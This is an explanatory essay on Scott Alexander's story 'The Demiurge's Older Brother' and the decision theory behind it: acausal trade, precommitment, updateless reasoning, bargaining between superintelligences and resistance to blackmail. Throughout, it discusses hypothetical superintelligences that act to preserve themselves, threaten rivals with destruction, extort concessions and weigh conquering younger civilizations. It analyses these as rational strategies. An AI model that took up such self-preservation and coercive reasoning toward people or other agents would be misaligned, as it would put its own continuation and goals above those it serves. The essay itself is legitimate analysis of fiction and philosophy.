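# "The Demiurge's Older Brother": Scott Alexander's story about cooperation between superintelligences that have never met

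## The story and the ideas it relies on

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* is a short science-fiction story by Scott Alexander, best known from the copy he posted on his blog Slate Star Codex in March 2017. Its main character is a newly made superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans at every task that matters for reaching its goals. Within moments of waking, it concludes that an older superintelligence almost certainly exists somewhere and will destroy it. It cannot contact the older one, so it argues with a simulation of it. By the end of the argument, it has committed to sharing with other superintelligences and to sparing precursor civilizations, the biological species that may one day build a superintelligence of their own.

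The story has probably lasted because it quickly introduces the idea that agents with no contact at all may still have reason to keep a bargain. Decision theorists take many pages to explain the same idea. LessWrong, the forum where much of the informal work on it appeared, lists the story first among the posts under its wiki entry *Acausal Trade*.

### Versions

The oldest surviving text is on the website of the essayist Gwern, whose *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* lists it as "Fermi Paradox" and dates it to 2011. In that version, the superintelligences go by the invented pronouns "ve" and "ver", and the simulated character is called Elder Brother. Alexander reposted the story on 21 March 2017 with a note that he had written it "about five years ago" for an old website that later went down. Taken strictly, that would mean 2012, but the phrase is approximate. He changed the pronouns to "it", renamed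 Elder Brother as Older Brother and smoothed some phrases, but kept the argument the same. The repost has 73 comments. A copy on LessWrong has only two, apparently because the site back-dated it in a bulk import and it never appeared on the front page.

### The plot

In 2,302,554,979 BC, a superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up on a planet in the core of a spiral galaxy. Its makers, a biological society on a dying world, hope it will bring them new life and prosperity, but the goal they have given it is to maximize a variable called A, whose definition fills a 3.9 Mb file.

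A machine built to maximize one quantity treats everything else only as a means or an obstacle. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which *Simulation-Aware Fermi Prior* (2025) describes as a superintelligence that might use up the universe for something trivial. So six milliseconds after waking, 9-tsiak starts looking for threats instead of starting with the dying planet, since its own destruction would mean the end of A. Some readers found this comic. One wrote that a programmer would be very annoyed to find an AI meant for a client's cupcake business designing weapons to destroy the universe. Another thought that the episode takes a few seconds at most, after which 9-tsiak can get on with A.

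In its threat analysis, 9-tsiak puts the probability of its own annihilation at about 1. The universe is 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in it. A rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead in resources and processing power, and would probably see 9-tsiak as a nuisance.

9-tsiak cannot win, but given thousands of years it could build weapons that leave whole cubic parsecs of space useless to the victor. With these it might extract a few concessions in return for surrender. It reasons that if it could negotiate eventually, it has no reason to wait, so it seals off a part of its mind and simulates the entity it most fears there.

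9-tsiak opens with a threat and the weapon schematics. The entity, Older Brother, greets it as Younger Brother and says that it is scared too. 9-tsiak calls this illogical, because the entity is a model of the oldest superintelligence, which has nobody to fear. Older Brother replies that it is the oldest but does not believe that it is. Like 9-tsiak, it woke with limited data, judged that it was very unlikely to be first, and spent its first milliseconds negotiating its surrender.

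Two superintelligences that don't know which of them is stronger can each promise to protect the other's values if it turns out to be the stronger one, so long as this is not too inconvenient. They might do this through a values handshake, in which both adopt a weighted mix of their goals, or a territorial agreement, in which the weaker one keeps its own star system. 9-tsiak agrees to keep this promise to every superintelligence that has also made it.

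Older Brother then wants 9-tsiak to promise to spare the civilization that would have built Older Brother, which cannot promote its values if it never exists. "Nonexistent beings hold no leverage," 9-tsiak answers. Older Brother threatens that if it does come to exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that was not committed to sparing Older Brother's makers. 9-tsiak objects that by then, carrying out the threat would gain Older Brother nothing. Older Brother tells it to look up Parfit's hitchhiker and concedes that the policy may be crazy, but says it is "crazy with a gun pointed straight at your head". 9-tsiak gives in. It also accepts a strict reading of "spare", which rules out probes and radio signals and requires camouflage over any large engineering works nearby. The simulation then shuts itself down.

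The second scene takes place in 2114, in a forested Pacific Northwest where people bring questions to a superintelligence called the Demiurge. A man named Alban has spent three years on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast, old universe shows no sign of other civilizations. When he asks what happened to all the aliens, the Demiurge answers, "I DID." Alban protests that the Demiurge is only sixty years old. It replies that it can save people without existing, and ends the audience. Alban walks out under a fake sky.

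Readers disagreed about whether that star is part of the camouflage that 9-tsiak promised or a sign that Alban lives in a simulation. The camouflage reading is better supported, since Alexander sets it up a page earlier, although Alban does mention people who work on problems inside simulated worlds.

### The title and a common misreading

In Plato and later in Gnostic religion, a demiurge is the maker of the material world. Alexander never states who the Demiurge's older brother is. On one reading it is 9-tsiak, which is Younger Brother in the dialogue but woke more than two billion years before Earth's Demiurge did. On this reading, the Demiurge is in the same position as the simulated Older Brother was. It did not exist yet and its makers needed protection, which is why it can take credit for the silence.

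A commenter called Naclador asked how a simulation run near the galactic centre could be the same thing as a machine that humans build around 2050. Another, rahien.din, answered that it need not be. He or she argued that every superintelligence would go through the same imagined conversation on waking and reach the same conclusions, so an algorithm that nobody has yet built protects each of them. This fits Older Brother's statement "I'm an algorithm". It also makes "older" and "younger" relative, since any superintelligence may be the older brother to some others and the younger brother to the rest.

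The story involves two promises, which summaries sometimes run together by saying that older superintelligences punish younger ones that fail to cooperate. The first promise is mutual insurance, and a superintelligence that declines it goes without cover. The threat of destruction comes only with the second promise, which protects species that have not yet built a superintelligence. No older superintelligence acts in the first scene, because the whole exchange happens inside 9-tsiak. 9-tsiak at first offers compromise only to those who have promised the same, but when it gives in to the second demand, it commits itself to compromise with "all existing superintelligences", without that condition.

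### Acausal trade

9-tsiak opens by "requesting acausal negotiation", using a term from decision theory. In an acausal trade, two agents who cannot communicate each do their part of a deal because they predict that the other will do the same.

The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with an agent and her psychological twin, who reason the same way but sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, defecting pays $1,000 more, so an agent who considers only the effects of her act will defect. Her twin does the same, and both leave with $1,000. An agent who recognizes that her twin will reason as she does sees that they will either both cooperate or both defect,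 so she cooperates.

Perfect twins are rare, but the same reasoning can apply to people who are somewhat less alike. Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality, imagined twenty strangers who may each ask for a billion dollars. A stranger who asks gets the money only if nobody else does. If they all reason alike, the best rule is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Each then has a chance of just under 2 percent of getting the money, whereas nobody gets anything if everyone asks.

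Acausal trade goes a step further, as LessWrong explains, because the traders need not resemble each other, share goals, or have any direct evidence that the other exists. For example, one agent's goal might need time and another's might need space, and neither knows in advance which kind of universe it will be in. If the first finds itself where space is plentiful and time is short, it can do little for itself but a great deal for the other. Both do better on average if each is disposed to help the other in this way.

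All this depends on the agents predicting each other. An agent could do this by knowing the other's source code, by simulating it, or by reasoning only from the fact that it is a powerful optimizer with a goal that takes resources. 9-tsiak uses simulation, but it has no data about any actual rival, and it calls Older Brother a "generic model". This is why rahien.din suspects that 9-tsiak has merely persuaded itself of principles that were in its own programming from the start.

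If a trader planned to promise and then back out at the last moment, a good enough predictor would foresee this and not cooperate in the first place. The weaker side must also have something the stronger side wants enough to trade for, which is a harder condition to meet. A newborn superintelligence facing a rival with an "invincible advantage" seems to fail it, and Alexander gets around this problem by having Older Brother appeal to shared ignorance.

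### Precommitment and Parfit's hitchhiker

Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action, even one that will bring no benefit then. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gives an extreme example of why someone would want to do this. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

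Older Brother cites a less exotic case, Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment, but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Academian and Heighn point out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the sacrifice comes after the benefit. Once in the city, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. But a traveller who foresees refusing cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave.

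Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. If the driver is right 99 times in 100 about honest and dishonest travellers alike, a traveller who would pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. One who would not pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. With these figures, the payer loses less on average once the driver's accuracy passes about 50.03 percent. The puzzle therefore works even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, as Yudkowsky notes in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*.

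### Causal and updateless decision theory

Which travellers survive depends on how they make decisions. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best effects, ignoring what the choice reveals about similar agents. In the city, paying can no longer cause the rescue, so a traveller who follows this rule would refuse, and for that reason never reaches the city. 9-tsiak reasons the same way in complaining that Older Brother would have no incentive to carry out its threat. Under standard game theory, following through on a costly threat is irrational, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes.

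An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its own situation. A policy is a plan that pairs each possible observation with an action. The best plan includes "If I find myself in the city, pay", and arriving in the city does not change that. Wei Dai set out the theory in a LessWrong post about two years before Alexander wrote the story. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009.

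*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes two changes that the theory makes to ordinary decision-making. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and it stops conditioning on what it has observed. The second change makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but it matters when an agent learns something that tempts it to back out of cooperating, as an older superintelligence would on meeting a weaker one.

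Parfit thought it irrational to act this way without a drug, a contract or some other device that compels one to. In the robbery, he argued, taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory is closely related to Dai's, hold that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Older Brother needs them to be right, or it needs a way to bind itself. A machine that can rewrite its own code may well have one. Luke Perrin, a reader of the story, observed that a superintelligence unable to precommit could build a successor that can. But a causal reasoner would rewrite itself only for future dilemmas and would go on reasoning causally in any that had already begun.

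Academic philosophers have mostly not taken up these theories. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and published his report to explain why their account struggles to win acceptance among philosophers and why he thinks it is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their agent must work out what would follow if a fixed mathematical function gave an output it does not give, and that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

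### The Fermi paradox

Alban's question goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" The age of the universe and the estimated number of habitable planets make many alien civilizations seem plausible, but there is no hard evidence of even one, past or present. This mismatch is called the Fermi paradox, although, as Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Fermi Paradox* explains, it is not a true logical paradox.

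In Alexander's story, older superintelligences exist and are keeping a promise. They hide as well as spare Earth, since a superintelligence could leave Earth untouched and still build where human telescopes would see it. One reader, pipsterate, more or less accepted that they would spare Earth but saw no need for them to hide. Older Brother does give a reason. If its makers watched nearby stars wink out and founded a religion on it, they might build a machine with different values. Another reader, Naclador, suggested that there may be no very old superintelligences, or that the oldest may be so far away that it has not reached Earth yet.

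## Why two superintelligences might agree to share

Older Brother's case for mutual insurance between superintelligences rests on three premises:

1. A superintelligence that has just woken is probably not the oldest.
2. When two superintelligences meet, the older one can destroy the younger.
3. The oldest superintelligence does not know, when it wakes, that it is the oldest.

If all three are true, every superintelligence starts with the same poor prospects, including the one that will win. Each then does better if, before learning which of them are stronger, they all promise to protect the weaker ones.

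Older Brother uses a model universe to show how the oldest superintelligence could be unaware that it is the oldest. The universe has two stars a thousand light years apart, with civilizations at about the same stage. Suppose one superintelligence wakes in year 0 and the other in year 400. Neither light nor ships from the first can reach the second star before year 1000, so the second also wakes without any sign of a rival. Each puts its chance of being first at about half.

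This ignorance ends in year 1000, when the first superintelligence sees the other star as it was in year 0, finds no rival there, and can conclude that it is the older one. The promise therefore matters only if the older one still keeps it after learning that it has won. The model also depends on the two waking at close to the same time. If the second had been due to wake in year 1400, the first could have arrived four centuries earlier.

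### Merging goals or dividing territory

Alexander's 2018 post *The Hour I First Believed* gives a fuller example of the values handshake, in which two superintelligences merge their goals into one weighted mix. Humans build a superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. The two agree that the human-made one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor can use each resource for the product it suits better and presents a united front to any third party.

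The weights do not translate directly into shares, however. Suppose that any atom can become part of either product, and that the successor maximizes 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. It will make only paperclips, because an atom always adds more to the total as part of a paperclip. It will make a mix only if each extra paperclip or thumbtack adds less value than the one before, or if the agreement fixes the proportions. If the value of each product grows with the logarithm of its quantity, the split is exactly 60-40. If it grows with the square root, the split is about 69-31.

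Fixed weights also assume that the two sides believe the same things. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob must tell a robot how to divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about its colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is more than the 20 from an equal split. No fixed weighting of their interests produces this policy. Two superintelligences with different beliefs would likewise expect to do better with weights that shift towards whichever one predicts events more accurately.

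A territorial agreement leaves the weaker superintelligence its own star system, and neither side has to rewrite itself. It wastes resources that one side holds and the other could have used better, but the stronger side gives up only one star.

In Alexander's story, the weaker superintelligence, 9-tsiak, expects "complete equality" with its predecessors, but in his later post, the 60-40 mix follows military strength. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) also expects each side's share to reflect its chance of winning. By that rule, a newborn superintelligence with almost no chance of winning would get almost nothing. It can hope for more only if the stronger side agreed to terms before knowing that it was stronger.

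### What the promise is worth

Suppose an agent wins with probability *p* and the winner takes all the resources, which count as 1. Without a promise, the agent's expected utility is *p*. With a promise that the winner gives the loser a share *w*, the agent gets 1 − *w* if it wins and *w* if it loses.

Whether the promise is an improvement depends on how the agent values resources. If its utility is linear, so that twice the resources are twice as good, its expected utility under the promise is *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*w*, which equals *p* + *w*(1 − 2*p*). At even odds (*p* = 1/2) the last term is zero, so the agent gains nothing from the promise. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the first small share adds a lot of utility and each later share of the same size adds less.

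| Chance of winning | Share promised | No promise | Linear agent with promise | Square-root agent with promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.905 |

At even odds, the promise is worth about as much to the square-root agent as raising its chance of victory from 50 to 63 percent. When it is a strong favourite, it refuses to promise a tenth but agrees to promise a hundredth. A linear agent in the same position refuses both.

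The Slate Star Codex commenter aphyer pointed out that the story seems to assume diminishing returns. A paperclip maximizer with linear utility would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. 9-tsiak may well have linear utility too, since it maximizes a variable called A and Alexander never states whether A grows more slowly as resources increase.

A linear agent wouldn't necessarily gain from the promise even if, like 9-tsiak, it thought its chance of winning was close to zero, because it would also owe more if it did win. Suppose ten superintelligences have equal chances and the winner must give each of the others 1 percent. A linear agent's expected utility is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1, the same as without the promise. A square-root agent's expected utility rises from 0.1 to about 0.185.

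Some agents would be even less willing to share. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain by the square of its size, so a 50% chance of getting all the matter is worth twice as much to it as a guarantee of half. He thinks such agents are rare. Agents with linear preferences may not be rare, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says that mutually beneficial trade between groups with such preferences seems much less likely.

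### When a linear agent would share

A linear agent has a reason to settle if fighting destroys something. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can go to war with a 50 percent chance of winning it all, but war costs each side $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the first side wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the total, both prefer peace when the first side's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂.

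The same reasoning changes the linear agent's answer in the table. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, an agent with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, from fighting. Promising a tenth to avoid the war gives it 0.82. *The Hour I First Believed* lists other drawbacks of war, such as spending on weapons instead of paperclips and the danger that a third party defeats the weakened victor. A losing superintelligence might also wreck the universe out of spite.

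Fearon's result holds even when both sides know exactly who would win, so it fits 9-tsiak's opening threat better than Older Brother's reply. A side with no chance of winning can still demand up to as much as the damage it could inflict.

Sharing can also be worthwhile when the agents need different things. In one of Tomasik's examples, paperclip makers want planets rich in iron and carbon, while a rival faction wants stars to power simulations of happy lives. Suppose planets make up 90 percent of the universe's value to the first side and 10 percent to the second, and stars make up the rest. At even odds, a war is worth 0.5 to each. If both sides keep a promise that the winner will leave the loser the resource it prefers, each is certain of 0.9. An agent that values resources linearly gains from this promise as long as its chance of winning is below 90 percent.

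### Superintelligences that know they are early

The age of the universe does not show that 9-tsiak is a latecomer unless superintelligences arise fairly often. If they are extremely rare, 12.8 billion years might pass without one.

Eponymous, another commenter, argued that a superintelligence born early in the universe's history would think it was probably older than any rival it meets. It would have more to gain by refusing, so the terms would have to favour older superintelligences. If they could estimate their rank by age very precisely and did not mind risk, the older one would take all the gains from cooperation. Naclador went further and argued that a very old superintelligence would have little reason to promise anything and would act aggressively.

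The square-root model partly supports Eponymous. An agent with a 90 percent chance of winning will promise at most about 4.8 percent, and one with a 99 percent chance about 0.04 percent. But the acceptable share never reaches zero, and the agent would still promise a rival one star in a billion unless it was more than about 99.998 percent sure of winning. So knowing one's age weakens the values handshake, at least on equal terms, much more than it weakens the territorial agreement. A linear agent with any advantage would refuse, unless war would waste resources or the two sides want different things.

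### Opposed goals

Older Brother says that most value systems are not directly opposed. KT objected that some are, and that a superintelligence facing a rival with directly opposing values might prefer war to a compromise that achieves almost none of its goal.

KT is right when goals are perfectly opposed. If one side wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible, any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. A 60-40 handshake in favor of the first would give the merged superintelligence 0.6 times a goal minus 0.4 times the same goal, which is 0.2 times that goal, so it would make as many paperclips as possible, just as the first side wanted. At 50-50, it would have no goal at all. Splitting territory does not help either, because the side that hates paperclips still loses with every one made in the other's territory.

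KT's evidence, however, was that biological species often compete for space and resources, which is a milder kind of conflict. Paperclip and thumbtack makers compete for the same metal, but neither objects to the other's product, so each can tolerate the other having some of the metal. Another reader, Murphy, suggested that some goals might be best served if the superintelligence destroyed itself and much of the nearby galaxies. An agent with such a goal would have little use for insurance.

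### Attack, defence and timing

The premise that the older superintelligence wins is also open to doubt. Jules suggested that a new superintelligence improves very quickly at first, then grows only as fast as it can absorb new solar systems. Since travel between stars is slow, a good location could then matter more than a head start. The insurance argument still holds, because it only requires each superintelligence to be unsure which is stronger, whatever the reason.

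How much a known loser can demand depends on the technology of war. Luke Perrin distinguished three cases:

- If attack is easy, the weaker side can ruin nearly all of its rival's stars, and the two might split everything equally.
- If attack is hard but the weaker side can burn its own stars, the stronger side is in a much better position and can probably extort resources.
- If nobody can destroy resources quickly, the weaker side can only enjoy what it has until the stronger arrives.

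Readers disagreed about which case is most likely. The commenter moridinamael expected attack to be easier than defence, while EGI thought giant lasers could shoot down approaching missiles. moridinamael replied that a constant hail of fast projectiles would still force the defender to use energy, perhaps enough to make concessions worthwhile.

Agreement can also be harder when attacking is easy. In Fearon's model, if striking first greatly improves a side's odds, there may be no division that both sides would stick to. Suppose war loses each side the equivalent of a fifth of what is at stake, and whoever strikes first wins 75 percent of the time. Each side then needs more than 55 percent to refrain from attacking, and they can't both have that much. Perrin's equal split assumes that the weaker side survives the first strike.

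9-tsiak's timing is especially poor because it would need thousands of years to build its weapons, and a stronger rival that found it early could attack before they were ready. Powell (2006) finds a similar problem in wars between states, where large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

### Why the winner would pay

Suppose the older superintelligence has learned that it came first and that it would lose nothing by going to war. Protecting the younger one uses up resources, and the younger one can give nothing in return. Under causal decision theory, the older one has no reason to protect it, even though the younger one would have been generous had their positions been reversed.

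One way around this is for every superintelligence to commit, as soon as it is created, to protecting only those weaker ones that have made the same commitment, which it can check by inspecting them. A new superintelligence then has an ordinary causal reason to commit, because an older one may come and inspect it. The oldest commits too, since it does not know that it is the oldest. But a new superintelligence gains nothing by committing if it believes that no older one has done so, and a universe in which nobody commits is just as stable.

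Updateless reasoning gives the two superintelligences another reason to share. *The Hour I First Believed* explains it with counterfactual mugging. God flips a coin and asks for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, God gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid after heads. Someone who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 on average. Alexander extends this to a rich person and a poor person who might have been born in each other's places. He admits that he skips over whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts and whether they made their resolutions before learning their positions. Both questions also arise for 9-tsiak and its rival.

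Similarity between the agents might also connect their decisions. If superintelligences reason alike, one that breaks its promise to a weaker rival has evidence that stronger ones will break theirs. This gives it a reason to keep its promise only if it might meet a stronger one. A superintelligence that knows it is the strongest would need a binding commitment or updateless reasoning. It is also unclear how similar the agents must be, and 9-tsiak and its rival come from different species and pursue different goals. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that philosophical work on such problems has discussed cooperation between agents that are not exact copies only informally.

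### Promises that nobody can check

MartMart asked what would happen if being able to break a promise were more valuable than being able to keep one. Eponymous replied that machines have a "superpower" humans lack if they can rewrite their code to make themselves keep a promise, on condition that another machine's code does the same. But Eponymous conceded that the trades in the story require one superintelligence to prove to another what its code is. If superintelligences become better at lying than at detecting lies, the universe will be full of betrayal. MartMart thought the mere possibility of this would stop the story's scheme.

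Naclador added that AIs are neural networks, which people train rather than program, so there is no source code to show. Another reader answered that at a deeper level a network and a program are the same kind of thing. That may be true, but even a fully visible network can be very hard to understand.

Game theorists have studied the prisoner's dilemma when it is played by programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise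 defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that this advantage disappears when cheating is invisible. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. 9-tsiak is in this position when it makes its promise, because it has not seen any rival's code. Two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other once they meet, but Tomasik doubts that those in distant galaxies could check on each other, because a cheater might destroy the inspectors. The theorem assumes that each side picks its program independently, so it does not rule out cooperation between agents whose choices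 are correlated because they reason alike.

Reliable promises could also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, warns that parties that can make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands. Two superintelligences that had each committed to taking 60 percent of the same resources would have to fight or break their word.

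### What a simulated rival can show

In *The Hour I First Believed*, two players each have a perfect simulation of the other's brain. A player who runs the simulation and finds that the other will cooperate has learned something about a real opponent. 9-tsiak talks to a generic model instead, so it can learn whether its own assumptions lead to a promise, but not whether any real superintelligence shares them.

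rahien.din's suspicion that 9-tsiak only rediscovered its own programming rests on a detail of the plot: 9-tsiak behaves as the promise requires before it has agreed to anything. It creates another mind, gives it a protected space and negotiates with it respectfully. A superintelligence without those habits might never have started the conversation.

9-tsiak does not need every superintelligence to agree, however. For the square-root agent with even odds of winning and a promised share of a tenth, keeping the promise lowers expected utility by about 0.026. The agent would gain about 0.158 if every stronger superintelligence kept the promise too, so it benefits overall if about one in six of them do. With only a 10 percent chance of winning, it needs fewer than one in fifty to do so. One suggestion on LessWrong is that an agent unsure who its trading partners are should weight its favours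 to each by the probability that the partner exists.

But 9-tsiak cannot get that probability from the simulation, because running it again would only repeat 9-tsiak's assumptions. The story's readers reached different policies when they thought through the same situation. Sigivald proposed hiding so well that no rival could attack, and Naclador agreed that this would probably be best for a latecomer. suntzuanime suggested promising to murder every younger superintelligence.

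## Why a superintelligence might spare species that have not yet built one

The insurance deal protects only superintelligences that already exist. A superintelligence could keep the deal and still wipe out every precursor civilization in its territory, and it would have a motive to, since each might build a rival. Older Brother's second demand, that 9-tsiak spare Older Brother's makers, is meant to close this gap. Older Brother may never exist, but if it does, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared them. 9-tsiak does not know which superintelligences exist, so this policy endangers it now. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, Older Brother would keep its word even though it gained nothing by doing so, because it acts as if its choices determine whether it comes to exist.

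9-tsiak cannot tell which species would have built Older Brother, so it promises to spare them all and to stay hidden from them.

Older Brother threatens to punish 9-tsiak for what it would have done, whether or not it has harmed anyone. To do this fairly, Older Brother would have to examine 9-tsiak's commitments as well as its record.

### Who could carry out the threat

Neither Alexander nor his readers fully work out who would punish 9-tsiak, so this analysis goes beyond the story. A superintelligence whose makers 9-tsiak destroyed never exists and, as the Slate Star Codex commenter Loquat pointed out, has no recourse. Any punisher must be a superintelligence that does exist. One younger than 9-tsiak would be too weak, because the story assumes that a lead of even a few days is decisive. An older one would have the power but no grievance of its own, because it was already awake when 9-tsiak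 woke, and 9-tsiak never had a chance to destroy its makers.

Distance does little to protect a newer superintelligence if 9-tsiak could have destroyed its makers before they built it. Suppose 9-tsiak wakes in year 0 and another species lives 1,000 light years away. If that species builds a superintelligence in year 900, the newcomer has at least a century to arm itself before 9-tsiak can arrive, but 9-tsiak could not have reached its makers in time to stop them. If the species builds it in year 1500, 9-tsiak could have destroyed the species first, and the newcomer starts 1,500 years behind.

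A younger superintelligence might still overtake 9-tsiak if it arose in a richer part of the galaxy. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make sparing species more dangerous, since any of them might build such a rival.

Older Brother can make more use of a superintelligence's uncertainty about whether others are older. When an older superintelligence woke, it too had reason to think that still older ones existed and that its makers had been at their mercy. Those makers would have been safer if every superintelligence punished those that destroy precursor civilizations. If the older superintelligence reasons updatelessly, or committed itself to that policy when it woke, it may therefore punish 9-tsiak for endangering species it has no connection to.

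This makes the threat workable again, because the punisher is now an older stranger enforcing a general rule. Punishment could also take little effort, since the stranger could refuse the insurance deal to any superintelligence that had not promised to spare precursors. However, the stranger would have to find out what 9-tsiak had done, perhaps millions of years earlier, and 9-tsiak would have had plenty of time to hide the evidence.

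### Why an agent that exists would care

Loquat's main objection was that 9-tsiak already exists and nothing it does can change that, so it might do best to make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer every species that has not yet built one. Loquat called this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

Chevron, another commenter, had compared the situation with Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave another containing $1,000. In the transparent version, the player can see that both boxes are full. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that with a 99 percent accurate predictor, a player disposed to leave the $1,000 gets about $990,000 on average, while one disposed to take both boxes gets about $11,000. Chevron suggested that a superintelligence unwilling to spare others would never have been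 allowed to exist, just as a greedy player would never have seen the $1,000,000.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is imperfect. Newcomb's predictor fills the box in response to the player's disposition, but the older superintelligences in the story spare every species, including those that would build a ruthless machine. 9-tsiak's existence is evidence about their policy, but it depends on 9-tsiak's own policy only if they all reason alike. Chevron withdrew the claim that a superintelligence can secure its own past existence and conceded that only future threats matter.

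Philosophers have argued over a similar case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Under this theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, people choose as if they were deciding what their decision procedure outputs everywhere it is used. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. Schwarz takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

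Heighn, who defends functional decision theory, thinks the case is unfair because the father follows that theory whatever the son follows. A son who reasons causally benefits from his father's sacrifice without making one himself. If father and son always used the same theory, such a son would probably never be born. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* answers that the son does exist, and that he is better off childless.

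9-tsiak is in the son's position. If older superintelligences would spare its makers whatever it does, it can benefit from their restraint and still destroy any species it likes. But if all superintelligences reason alike, a policy of destroying species that have not yet built one would probably have prevented 9-tsiak from existing. Even then, 9-tsiak would count this as a reason to spare them only if it used an updateless decision theory. A causal reasoner would respond only to the prospect of punishment.

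### Whether to give in to threats

The commenter sidereal had a shorter answer to Older Brother: "I don't negotiate with counterfactual terrorists." The decision theory Older Brother appeals to gives this answer considerable support.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if sure that the AI will pay. A causal reasoner would pay after the release, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the AI were one that would refuse to pay.

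Yudkowsky and Soares show that refusing to pay can be the better policy even if the blackmailer makes mistakes. In their version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, while paying always costs $1,000. Their agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, and would pay only if the error rate rose above 0.1 percent.

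9-tsiak could accept everything Older Brother says about Parfit's hitchhiker and still refuse. Older Brother's best reply is that it has committed to punishing refusers without checking whether 9-tsiak will give in, which is what makes it "crazy with a gun". Refusing does not deter a threatener like that. But a superintelligence would have little reason to make that commitment unless it expected most others to give in, because otherwise it would have to fight a series of pointless wars.

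It is also debatable whether Older Brother is extorting anything. *Extortion and trade negotiations* explains that this depends on what counts as the default outcome. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory. Older Brother is extorting a concession if the default is that 9-tsiak takes every planet it can reach, but it is defending its makers if the default is that inhabited planets are left alone. An agent that refuses to give in to extortion would still have to decide whether it is being extorted.

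### Commitment races

If refusing and threatening both work best when the other side expects them, each side has an incentive to commit before learning what the other has done. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who care only about future consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to anyone whose threat is credible. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

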